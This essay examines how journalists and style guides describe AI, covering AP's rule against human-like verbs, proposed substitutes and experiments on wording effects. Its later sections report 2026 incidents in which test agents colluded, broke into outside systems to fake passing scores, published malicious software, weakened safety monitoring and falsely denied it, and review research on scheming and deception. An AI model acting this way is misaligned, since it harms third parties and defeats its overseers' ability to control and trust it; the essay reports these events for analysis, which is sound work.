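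The rest of the sales pitch barely changed. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, found that the new German page was a translation of the American one with a new product name. Tesla still told buyers that the car would drive them "almost anywhere" under their supervision, and ended the page with a section titled "The future is autonomous". The Cadillac experiment paired the cautious name with cautious text and pictures, so there is no evidence that the name would have worked alone. The agreement's other term may do more for safety. Germany will support a version that exceeds the speed limit by at most 10%, whereas the version approved in the Netherlands reportedly allows up to 50%.

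Since 2023, California has barred carmakers from naming or describing a partial automation feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to believe the car is autonomous. The law doesn't list banned words, so a company can't avoid it by switching to a synonym. But violations are hard to prove, because Tesla and the DMV would disagree about what a reasonable person believes.

A survey like Teoh's could settle much of that argument before a car goes on sale. The carmaker would give several hundred drivers the proposed name and several hundred others the common name, and ask both groups what they could safely do while the system was on. If many more people in the first group thought they could text or sleep, the regulator would reject the proposed name. The test should include the advertisement as well as the name. It should also count people who wrongly think that a hands-free system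 needs their hands on the wheel, because otherwise carmakers would learn to pass by choosing uninformative names.

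## The Associated Press rule against human-like language for AI

Since 2023, the Associated Press (AP) stylebook has discouraged describing AI with human-like verbs, such as saying that a chatbot "understands" a question. Some critics of AI journalism fear that these verbs make readers trust a chatbot's answers too much, similar to the effect of the name "Autopilot" on drivers. Nearly half of the drivers who heard only that name thought they could safely take their hands off the wheel. Current Affairs' *How the AP Stylebook Warps Reality to Serve Power* lists the Chicago Tribune, Newsweek and Gannett's hundreds of daily and weekly papers among the stylebook's users.

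### From the 2023 chapter to the 2026 post

AP added a chapter on AI to its stylebook on 17 August 2023, with entries for ten terms. In *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, Meir wrote that journalists should avoid language that gives AI systems human characteristics and should not call a system "he" or "she". They should also remember that the people who build these systems have their own biases and aims.

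The stylebook's 58th edition, published in May 2026, has a longer chapter on AI. *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) describes three of the additions. AP defines an "AI agent" as a system designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution, and wants writers to explain what a particular agent is for. "AI slop" means low-quality, mass-produced content made with AI. AP advises writers to keep "vibe coding", slang for writing computer code with AI tools, inside quotations. AP therefore accepts at least one word borrowed from human life, "agent", which ordinarily means a person who acts for someone else, provided the writer explains it.

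On 23 September 2026 AP's stylebook account posted on X that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand", and reminded writers not to give them human characteristics. The advice dated from 2023, but AP had announced that year's chapter without making any claim about whether machines have minds. The flat statement in the post started an argument.

### A rule about verbs and a rule about facts

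AP's AI chapter tells writers to replace human verbs and pronouns when describing AI. It also tells them to explain how a system works, where organisations use it, how well it performs, whether anyone regulates it, who makes money from it and which communities it may harm. AP warns against quoting company representatives on the power of their technology without checking what they say.

The two rules affect a text very differently. Suppose a reporter writes this about an invented case:

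> The AI decided to reject her loan application.

A writer who follows only the replacement rule changes the verb:

> The AI system generated a rejection of her loan application.

Readers still can't tell who built the system or who chose to rely on it. A writer who follows the content rule has to find out:

> Northfield Bank rejected her loan application because software it bought from a company called Credita scored her below the bank's cut-off. Neither company has published how often the software underrates reliable borrowers.

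The applicant now knows whom to complain to, and "decided" has gone without anyone having to ban it.

The content rule is much harder to follow than the verb rule. An editor can find "thinks" and "wants" with a text search, but finding out how well a system performs may take days and require records that the company won't release. Newsrooms will therefore probably follow the verb rule more closely, although following the content rule gives readers more information.

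AP's content rule advises journalists not to focus "entirely on far-off futures" at the expense of present concerns. This advice could lead to missed warnings. "Entirely" leaves room for both, but a reporter short of space may cut the future danger first. Nobody can be sure which dangers are far off, and a warning is most useful while there is still time to act on it.

### Aspen Digital's rubric and Bender and Inie's substitutes

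Aspen Digital (2026), part of the American think tank the Aspen Institute, published a rubric for good reporting on AI when it revived an award for such work. The rubric recommends verbs suited to non-living systems, such as "generates" instead of "writes", and sentences that name the people or companies responsible. Unlike AP's short post, it makes an exception for human terms in similes or scare quotes.

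Most of Aspen Digital's rubric concerns facts. Reporters should specify the kind of system, what its makers designed it for, its strengths and limitations, and where any data came from. If people use a car dealer's customer-service chatbot for mental health support, for example, the article should mention its original purpose. Instead of "Human Resources AI", a reporter might write "an emotion recognition system that scores interview recordings". That phrase still contains a human-sounding word, "recognition", but a job applicant would learn far more from it.

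Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Nanna Inie, a researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen, would replace "recognition" too. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), they propose substitutes for about 15 common terms, starting with "probabilistic automation" for "artificial intelligence". The table shows five of the others and how each affects the information in a sentence.

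| Usual wording | Proposed substitute | Effect on the information |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Image labelling | Describes the same task |
| ChatGPT assisted students | The students used ChatGPT | Shows who acted, and no longer implies that ChatGPT helped |
| Chatbots are good at… | Chatbots are good for… | Replaces a claim about ability with one about usefulness |
| Hallucination | Undesirable output | Omits that the output was false |
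| AI agent | Probabilistic, unverified software manipulator | Adds a criticism |

The first two would improve many articles and have no drawbacks. The third changes the claim, because a chatbot may be very good at writing fake reviews without being good for anyone. The last is partly a joke, since Bender and Inie like its unpleasant acronym, PUSM, and invite better suggestions. A newspaper could not use it as a neutral term, and "unverified" would be wrong for any system whose results someone checks.

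Bender and Inie admit that some substitutes are clunky, but they think the extra effort is useful because it makes people think about what the technology does. They offer no replacement for words that imply emotion, such as "struggles", because they think computers have no emotional states to describe.

### Inflated expectations and hidden responsibility

The two main arguments for the rule are that human-like wording exaggerates what AI systems can do and hides the people behind them. Bender and Inie (2026) make both arguments in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*. They argue that words such as "reasoning" lead people to expect more than a system can deliver and then to rely on it too much.

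Computer scientists have worried about this since at least 1976, when Drew McDermott complained about researchers who named the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling it "G0034" and then seeing whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. An editor can test an article in a similar way, by removing the flattering verb and checking whether the article still gives readers reason to think the system is capable. If it doesn't, the article contained no evidence for the claim.

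The argument about responsibility is strongest in law. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) objects to phrases such as "AI makes a decision", because people choose the data, the thresholds and whether to act on the result. It recommends that legislation use "decide" only for acts by people and institutions. A law or official guidance could replace "AI verifies identity" with a statement of which contractor runs a face-matching program, who developed it, what data they used and what thresholds apply. A law has to give duties to someone, so a sentence without a responsible person or company is a practical defect even if it misleads no one about machines.

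Others think human-like wording frightens people. In *AI needs a new vocabulary*, an opinion column in a trade magazine for publishers, Davis argues that describing AI in terms of motives and emotions can exaggerate the threats. Critics make similar complaints about headlines in which AI systems "scheme", and Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* rejects the phrase "go rogue".

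The rule's supporters therefore expect it to reduce both trust in AI and fear of it. That would make readers' beliefs more accurate only if readers now trust or fear AI too much.

### The critics' reply

*AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) is an unsympathetic collection of reactions to AP's September post. Alan Rozenshtein, who works at the AI company Anthropic, doubted that a style guide should make confident claims about metaphysics. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that AI systems clearly think and understand. He argued that a definition of "think" must be bad if it excludes a system able to solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar prize. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that an AP film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving.

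All three work for companies that benefit when people think highly of AI, which is a reason to examine their arguments but not to dismiss them.

Ball's argument is persuasive for two of AP's four verbs. In one ordinary sense, people understand an instruction if they can carry it out, explain it and notice when it is nonsensical. Many current AI systems do these things, so AP's statement is false in this sense. In another sense, understanding requires conscious experience, and there is no agreed way to check whether a machine has that. AP's post did not specify which sense it meant.

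"Feel" usually has the second meaning, and solving mathematical problems is not evidence of feeling. "Want" is in between, because a system may keep working towards a target when something blocks it, which is part of what people mean by wanting, without experiencing longing. AP treated the four verbs alike, although the evidence differs for each.

AP also defined anthropomorphizing as ascribing human traits, emotions or behaviours to non-human things, such as animals. But dogs feel fear, and newspapers report this without misleading anyone. Whether a trait belongs only to humans is a factual question, and the answer may change with the evidence.

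The post has the same weakness as WHO's statement that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne", because it presents an open question as settled. AP could keep its rule and give a reason that doesn't depend on settling the dispute:

> Researchers disagree about whether AI systems think or understand. Describe what the system did and how well it did it.

Shevlin's comparison with Optimus Prime is weaker, because nobody relies on a fictional robot for medical advice. But his general point was that people routinely use such language without meaning it literally. A driver who complains that the car "doesn't want to start" doesn't believe the car has desires. The Blog of the APA (2024), published by the American Philosophical Association, points out that human terms help people write effective prompts, anticipate what a chatbot will do and describe its errors to others. A user who hears "It thinks you mean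 a river bank" knows at once what has gone wrong and how to fix it. The post also warns that people, including developers, can slip from using these terms as shorthand into believing them literally.

Following the AP rule by just swapping the verb can also make a description less informative. "The model understands Spanish" is vague, but "the model processes Spanish" is even less informative, since any word processor can do that. "The model answers questions in Spanish as accurately as in English" satisfies both AP and Ball, and a reporter can check it.

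### "Hallucination" and its rivals

The best-known human-like term for an AI failure is "hallucination", which people use when a chatbot presents false information as true. In August 2026 someone used the social network Bluesky to ask AP to ban the term from news reports as an "inaccurate, industry-friendly term". According to PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026), AP did not seem ready to change its position but was open to discussing it.

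Bender objected in 2022 that the word suggests a model perceives things. Brookings makes the more practical objection that it lumps together problems with different causes, such as missing source material, unclear prompts, manipulated training data, and plausible text that nobody has checked. A reader who knows the cause can address it, for example by supplying the missing document or rewriting the question.

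Briefly's *Stop saying AI 'hallucinates'* summarises the case for replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation". A hallucination is a conscious perception of something that isn't there. In psychology, confabulation means filling gaps in memory with false details, without intending to deceive. That is closer to what happens when a chatbot invents citations, because the text is fluent and false and nobody meant to lie. But "confabulation" also describes something that happens in human minds, so it breaks AP's rule just as clearly. Far fewer readers know the word, and those who look it up will find descriptions of memory disorders.

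Bender and Inie's term "undesirable output" avoids human-like language but is too broad. An insult, a recipe for poison and an invented court case are all undesirable, and readers need to know which one the chatbot produced.

Aspen Digital lists "hallucination" among terms whose meaning varies by context, and recommends defining such terms where appropriate. That seems better than a ban, since readers have had years to learn roughly what the word means. Where there is space, though, a reporter can usually replace the word with the facts, for example "the chatbot cited three court cases that do not exist". Citing a company's test results would also tell readers how often this happens.

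### What the experiments found

The argument that human-like wording inflates expectations depends on readers responding to that wording. Three recent experiments tested versions of this assumption, and none found much overall effect.

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, invented eight pairs of AI products, such as two tutoring apps or two drones, and wrote two short sales pitches for each product, one with human-like wording and one without. For each pair, participants saw one product, chosen at random, described in human terms and the other in plain terms. They then said which product they would trust more, which they thought would give its users better results, or both. The two studies had 954 participants in total.

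Overall, participants were no more likely to choose the product with the human-like description. Bender, a leading advocate of plainer wording, helped run the experiment, which did not support one of the main arguments for that wording.

One exception was in the first study, where the human-like pitches for recommendation systems and personal assistants presented the product as a thinker that "knows" or "decides". When people chose which of these products they would trust for themselves, they picked the human-like version in 363 of 642 choices, or 57%, where 50% would mean no effect (p = 0.001). The human-like pitches for autonomous vehicles presented the product as an agent that acts independently, and people picked those in only 162 of 314 choices (52%), a difference from 50% that chance could easily explain. Inie and colleagues concluded that the combination of product and type of wording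 mattered more than whether the wording was human-like.

The 57% to 43% split is modest, but it concerns verbs of thought, which AP singled out. The study's design also makes small preferences visible, because people have to choose between two fictional apps even if they are almost indifferent. They may choose one because of a single word that would never persuade them to buy it.

John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy published a related experiment in 2025 on describing AI in cars as "trustworthy" or "reliable". People usually call other people trustworthy, while a machine can be reliable without having a character. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* that anthropomorphic language did not affect people's judgements of the products overall.

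Hou and colleagues ran the closest test of AP's rule. Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans online and randomly assigned each to read a seven- or eight-page packet of extracts from three published articles. The packets covered either large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or the recommendation systems that suggest films or products. Each packet had one version in human-like language and one in plain language. After the researchers excluded people who did badly on a reading test, 815 participants remained.

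The edits changed more than verbs. The human-like text on language models included the claim that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". In the packet on recommendation systems, "smart engines" that make predictions became algorithms that companies use to make predictions. This second edit also identified who was responsible, as Aspen Digital and Bender and Inie recommend.

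Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of AI, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. The researchers calculated a Bayes factor for each of 13 measures. A factor of 5 for "no effect" means the results were five times as probable if the wording made no difference as if it made a difference of a plausible size.

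| Human-like against plain wording | Measures favouring no difference | Inconclusive | Measures favouring a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both technologies combined | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Language models | 7 | 5 | 1 (weak evidence) |
| Recommendation systems | 10 | 3 | 0 |

The single weak effect concerned whether AI will match human teachers within 10 to 20 years. With so many comparisons, one result like this could easily arise by chance.

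The combined results are also evidence against a simple version of the argument about responsibility. Participants read short stories, such as one about a restaurant chatbot that gave a customer the wrong opening hours, and ranked the user, the company and the AI system by blame. Reading about systems that think and decide did not lead people to blame the company less. Naming the company may still matter in a particular news story, because readers can't blame a firm they have never heard of.

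#### Articles that warned of danger

A fifth group of 97 people read articles about severe risks from AI, including a comparison with the power of nuclear weapons. After one sitting, they saw AI's effect on society as less positive (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (a Bayes factor of about 37). Their views on whether users or companies were to blame, and on whether AI would replace workers, hardly changed. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI.

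These results compare the group only with itself, before and after reading. The questions on safety testing differed between the two surveys, which may explain some of the change in those answers. The question about AI's effect on society was the same in both, and the shift in answers was too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

Facts and arguments about danger therefore changed opinions more than verbs did, much as Feldman and Hart found that the subject of a climate post had more effect than the name it used for climate change. But the experiment can't show whether the warnings made anyone's beliefs more accurate, because the articles on danger were not written to be balanced and the survey had no correct answers to compare opinions with.

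The people who read the warnings also used more human-like language when they later described a chatbot conversation. Among people who read the neutral packets, the wording made no clear difference.

### What one neutral reading can't rule out

The most obvious gap is that Hou and colleagues measured what happened after one session, while a newspaper reader may meet "the AI thinks" every day for years. Their participants had also lived through several years of public discussion about chatbots, so a single packet, whether its language was plain or human-like, may do little to change the views they already held.

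A small effect could also have gone unnoticed. By conventional standards, comparing the 366 people who read human-like text with the 352 who read plain text would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.21 standard deviations or more. In the meta-analysis of messages about vaccination and disease, texts written to raise people's sense of risk did so by only about 0.16 standard deviations. A change of verbs would probably have a smaller effect. That could still matter with a large readership, since a change that affects one reader in 200 would affect 5,000 in a million.

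The choice of texts matters too. Hou and colleagues used neutral explanatory articles so that opinions about AI in the text would not obscure the effect of the wording. But seven pages of explanation give readers plenty of other information about what a system does, unlike the short description in the experiment on the word "abuser". A headline that a chatbot "lied" to a patient gives readers much less information, and the verb may be their only clue to whether anyone intended the harm. None of the three experiments tested a report of an incident.

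They also did not test how people behave. Someone can give the same answers about AI's effect on society after reading either packet and still be more willing to follow a medical chatbot whose maker says it "understands" symptoms. The participants were attentive adults, whereas Bender and Inie are particularly concerned about people who are prone to delusions or emotionally dependent on chatbots.

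There is better evidence that people respond to human-like design. Brookings cites research in which realistic voices, named characters and displays of personality made people trust a system more. AP can ask reporters not to write that a chatbot cares about its users, but it can't stop a company's chatbot from telling users that it cares. Bender and Inie cite some research that found people expect more competence from a system called "artificial intelligence" than from one called, for example, a "decision support system". Newspapers can hardly avoid the term "artificial intelligence", and AP doesn't ask them to.

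### Human-like verbs in the news

Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune, who teach English at Iowa State University, studied how often news writing from around the world used human-like language for AI. News From The States reports that they were surprised to find that journalists did not typically describe AI in human terms. Even verbs such as "learns" did not always imply that AI was like a person when the researchers read them in context.

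Shardlow, Williams and colleagues seem to contradict this in *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*. They found some human-like description of AI in 88% of the news articles they examined and in 74% of the summaries of papers from a leading conference on language technology.

Both findings can be right because the two teams counted different things. If each sentence about AI has a 5% chance of containing human-like wording, an article with 40 of these sentences has an 87% chance of containing at least one example (1 − 0.95^40). Journalists could therefore use such wording rarely and still use it in most long articles. The two teams may also have defined human-like wording differently, since some readers see "the model learns" as a standard technical phrase and others see it as a comparison to humans.

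The low frequency that Mackiewicz and Aune found does not show that AP's rule works. To credit the rule, a researcher would need to know how journalists wrote before August 2023, and whether newsrooms that follow AP changed more than those that don't. Much of the world's press never adopted the stylebook. Journalists may also have avoided "the AI believes" all along because it sounds odd.

A better study is possible because the stylebook is so widely used in the United States. A researcher could compare how the wording of articles about AI changed from 2021 to 2026 in the Gannett papers and in British papers with their own style guides. The same articles could show whether more reporters now state who built a system and how often it fails. Counting verbs would be quicker, but checking for those details would test the part of AP's chapter that gives readers more information.

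## Wording the AI agent break-ins of 2026

AP's advice on human-like verbs is hardest to follow when an AI system does damage that nobody asked for, because readers then need to know who acted and on whose orders. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data online. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. Many journalists wrote that the agents had "gone rogue", and critics replied that software cannot go rogue. The companies used their own wording, some of which Anthropic has since withdrawn.

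### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack. It asked each agent to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and told it that any other method would fail the test. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without the internet. But about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

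Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. METR concluded that they broke in mainly to get information about the scoring system, so that they could fake a pass. Stealing the answers, the motive Fortune (2026) reported in July, was only part of it. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack fell outside the task. One agent's reasoning ended: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. METR found that between three and six agents raised the idea of alerting a human in their reasoning, but found none that did so.

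The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and had the right to remove non-public information, but METR reports that any removals important to the conclusions are marked in the text. The records were so long that the investigators had other AI agents do most of the reading, and those agents made mistakes.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that its agents also broke into the company's own research systems and that it missed early signs. One of its teams noticed forbidden messages and internet access in late May. OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced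 the break-in.

Anthropic's models were instead instructed to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret data. Anthropic told them they had no internet access and set no limits on where they could look. The machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four resulting incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. An unreleased research model broke into strangers' accounts and stopped when it concluded in its reasoning that they were real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered outside systems in January. Anthropic found no attempt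 to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned task.

### Playing events up and playing them down

*No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Hiltzik, 2026) reports that "gone rogue" is the most common description of these events. The phrase exaggerates, because it suggests that a system turned on its owners for its own reasons, whereas OpenAI's agents were trying to pass the test OpenAI had set them.

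But the phrase also understates what happened, because a rogue is an exception in a group that otherwise behaves well. METR found that, of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

The phrase "going rogue" can also shift blame away from the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) appeared the day after OpenAI's first announcement, a month before OpenAI published its account of the signs it had missed. TechSpot also wrote that Anthropic's models "went rogue". The phrase fits even less well there, because Anthropic had told the models to hack something and misinformed them about where they were.

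The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went further, describing a series of "secret AI civilizations" inside OpenAI. The consciousness researcher Anil Seth called this account "dangerously misleading" because it described the agents in human terms, though he granted that they had done "unexpectedly bad things" (Hurley 2026, *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*).

Other words made the events sound less serious. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) called the attack an "accidental hack". OpenAI didn't intend it, but "accidental" suggests a slip, and hundreds of agents worked on the attack for days while writing in their reasoning that it was out of bounds. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

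"Warning shot", which OpenAI also used, tells readers that worse may follow but understates the harm already done. One of METR's investigators used it as a warning, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this might be the last such warning. But a warning shot deliberately misses, and this attack hit a real company and exposed some of its private data. When the company responsible uses the phrase, it presents damage to another company as a lesson for everyone. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins said that OpenAI's first announcement was publicity first and an apology second.

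In October, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. "Benign" is a conclusion about the cause, which OpenAI had not found, so "we do not know why" would have been accurate.

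Anthropic's wording changed the most. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic judged the events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software around a model, and alignment means a model acts as its developers intend.) Anthropic's main reason was that Claude "believed" the real systems were part of the simulation.

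Anthropic tested that explanation by rerunning the Mythos 5 episode from various points, with the record edited to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour did not change much until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed each piece of evidence on its own to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to take it as a sign of a real system.

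In September the company conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. It now describes the behaviour as misaligned and attributes it to "biased reasoning", which means interpreting evidence to justify continuing, and "recklessness", which means being willing to cause harm to complete a task.

The human verb in "Claude believed it was in a simulation" worked as an excuse by making the model sound like a person who made an honest mistake. AP's rule would have improved the July post, because the alternative, "Claude's written reasoning repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation," was true then and still is.

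AI systems can introduce the same slant when they write summaries. One of OpenAI's agents sent Hugging Face a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description. The AI agent that METR used to summarise the episode did not make clear that the change was malicious and its description deceptive. The investigators had to check the summary to find and correct this.

### Is "rogue" the wrong word?

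In her Columbia Journalism Review column against the word "rogue", Anika Collier Navaroli compares OpenAI's agents to a child in her family who worked out a hotel's Wi-Fi password. Nobody would say that the child had escaped containment or attained superintelligence. She also makes the more serious, familiar point that human-like language draws attention away from the people who designed the system.

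Davis likewise objects that human terms exaggerate the threat. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that such terms misdirect public concern and derail regulation, and that panic about rogue machine minds is as misguided as utopian hype. Archer (2026) also rejects the word "rogue" in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, which is subtitled "But they still pose risks."

Navaroli's comparison leaves out that the child and the agents had both done something nobody had asked for. That is the main reason the events matter, and writers can easily lose it when they try not to give software any agency. Bender and Inie advise writers to assign agency to the people who use a system, not to the system. "OpenAI hacked Hugging Face" follows this advice but wrongly suggests that someone at OpenAI gave the order. "A security breach took place during an OpenAI test" avoids that mistake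 but omits who or what caused the breach.

OpenAI itself refers to dangerous actions "that no human directed". If an employee had ordered the attack, OpenAI could discipline that person, but since no one did, it has to change how it trains, confines and watches its agents.

Reporting that nobody asked for the break-in can also help the company, however. Hutchins told Straight Arrow that the law on AI-enabled hacking is unclear, and that the offence depends on knowingly breaking in. "The AI acted on its own" is therefore close to a legal defence, and it misleads readers unless the writer adds what the company failed to do. A reporter can still include this fact without the word "rogue", provided the same passage explains who gave the agents their task and who was supposed to be monitoring them.

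### What "scheming" and "deception" require

AI safety researchers use a narrower word, "scheming", for covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want from the system. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, argued that the evidence was too weak to settle whether current models scheme. They compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

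A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers collected many such moments without asking how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every exchange between his own chimpanzee and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in research on scheming. In one well-known story, the language model GPT-4 hired a worker online and falsely told the worker it was blind. Fewer people know that a researcher had suggested the hiring website and operated the browser. In another example, models sometimes ignore an order to shut down when they also have an order to finish a task. The researchers point out that a model might waver just as much if it had to recommend one dessert after learning that another was better, which nobody would call a threat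 to humanity.

Summerfield and colleagues ask researchers to define in advance what would count as scheming, to report how often a behaviour occurs along with any striking example, and to run control conditions that could rule out more ordinary explanations, such as a model simply following instructions. They call a behaviour "deception" only if the system misleads someone with false information while privately holding an accurate picture of the truth. Without evidence that the system held that accurate picture, the falsehood may just be a mistake.

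Their complaint about contrived scenarios doesn't apply to the Hugging Face attack, which had a real victim, but their definitions still help to describe it. "Scheming" fits poorly because its definition includes the word "covertly". METR found faked entries in about 7% of the agents' records, but the reasoning behind them was about fooling an automated scorer and very rarely mentioned hiding anything from people. "Deception" fits the disguised code change well, since the agent that described the change as routine diagnostics had written the attack itself.

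*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) sets a stricter standard for calling behavior deceptive. It describes a hypothetical program that tosses two coins, one to decide whether to trade on inside information and the other to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the program will trade and not admit it. The result looks like a cover-up, but nothing in the program chose to mislead anyone.

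Language models also pick their words partly at random, so a model that gives the truth a high probability will still sometimes produce a falsehood. Shkolnikov would instead check which answer the model gave a higher probability, and then whether the falsehood gives the model an advantage. If a model denies trades it made more readily than it admits to trades it never made, the advantage of misleading people is probably affecting its answers.

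He also warns against treating a model's later explanation as evidence of what led to the act, because the model may have produced it only because someone asked. Nor should researchers conclude that a model invented a deceptive strategy that it could have copied from its training data or its prompt. In experiments on two families of models, he found deceptive-looking behaviour without the mechanism that researchers had proposed for it. But he also found direct evidence that what the listener knows can affect a model's preference for a false answer.

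Shkolnikov's tests require access to a model's internal scores, which reporters don't have. His last distinction, whether the strategy came from the model or from its training, matters little to a victim, who loses the same data either way. He agrees that such behaviour can do harm in both cases. Summerfield and colleagues propose a test that is more practical for news. A reporter can write "deceived" when the records show both the false statement and the accurate information behind it, and otherwise write that the statement was false.

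Summerfield and colleagues reject the argument that scheming would be so dangerous that researchers should accept any sign of it as evidence. They say the stakes shouldn't affect how anyone judges the evidence, and that claims which fail under scrutiny damage the whole field. They are right about how to describe the evidence, but a label such as "suspected deception", modelled on "suspected airborne", would warn people early without overstating what researchers know.

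### One event, three ways

A sensational report of the July attack might read:

> A swarm of rogue AIs escaped from OpenAI's lab and went on a hacking spree.

A report that gives nobody any agency might read:

> Unauthorised access to Hugging Face systems occurred during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI.

A report that names the company, the instruction and the unrequested act might read:

> OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, and told them to break into a practice program by one specified route. About 700 of them broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which no person had told them to do. OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring on the test and had missed warning signs since late May. It has tightened its controls, but expects other developers' AI to be capable of similar attacks soon.

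| | Who is responsible? | Did anyone order it? | Could it recur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensational | Blames only the AIs | Suggests not, but omits what the agents' task was | Suggests it could happen at any time, without giving a reason |
| Without agency | Names OpenAI only as the place where it happened | Doesn't say, so readers may suspect an employee or an outside hacker | Doesn't say, and sounds like a one-off |
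| Company, instruction and act | Names OpenAI and what it failed to do | States the instruction and that no person ordered the attack | Gives the conditions that allowed it and the reason to expect more |

The detailed report is by far the longest, but its main point fits in the headline "OpenAI test agents hacked another company without being told to". It also follows AP's rule, because "hacked" and "broke into" describe what the agents did without taking a view on whether they think or want anything. "No person" is more accurate than "nobody" because the agents gave each other orders. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated over an unauthorised step until another agent told it to go ahead.

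The same approach gives a very different account of Claude Mythos 5:

Anthropic told its model to hack a fictional company and wrongly said the model had no internet access. The model published malicious software in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

This time the company had ordered a different attack and had given the model false information about its surroundings. Readers can judge how much to blame each of these. A longer article should also cover Anthropic's later experiments, because they suggest that correct information would not always have stopped the model.

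On 22 July nobody outside OpenAI could have written the detailed report. Two days later Fortune reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions about the attack and that other AI executives were demanding details. A reporter could have written that day that OpenAI had not disclosed what it had told the agents to do. Readers would then have known what information was missing, whereas the word "rogue" gave them a guess.

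The table compares only what each text contains, and readers might still remember the swarm.

### Incident and hazard

In 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published definitions that officials could use in place of improvised terms. It defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights or other legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" such an incident.

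The attack on Hugging Face was probably an incident under this definition, as harm to property or a violation of rights, although the list doesn't mention computer break-ins. The forbidden messages and internet access that OpenAI's team noticed in late May were a hazard because they could plausibly have led to harm outside the company, though they had not yet done so as far as OpenAI has disclosed. They did lead to such harm in July.

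Officials can therefore use "hazard" in early warnings, because the word requires only that harm be plausible. They can do so without claiming that a model schemed, deceived anyone or went rogue, and without waiting for researchers to settle the question. WHO, by contrast, wanted a demonstration before it would call COVID-19 airborne.

The definition has two weaknesses. "Plausibly" is as vague as "may", and readers would soon ignore the word "hazard" if it covered every odd laboratory result. The definition also starts from an event or circumstance, so it suits a warning sign that someone has already seen better than a forecast, such as a researcher's argument that next year's models will be able to do something this year's can't.

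A definition also can't make anyone report a problem. In OpenAI's case, the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what their colleagues had seen in May, and the public learned of it only in August. A rule requiring companies to report hazards to a regulator within, say, 30 days would have brought the May signs to outside attention before the attack, whatever the report called them.

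## Stating what a model can do: task-length figures and reporting checklists

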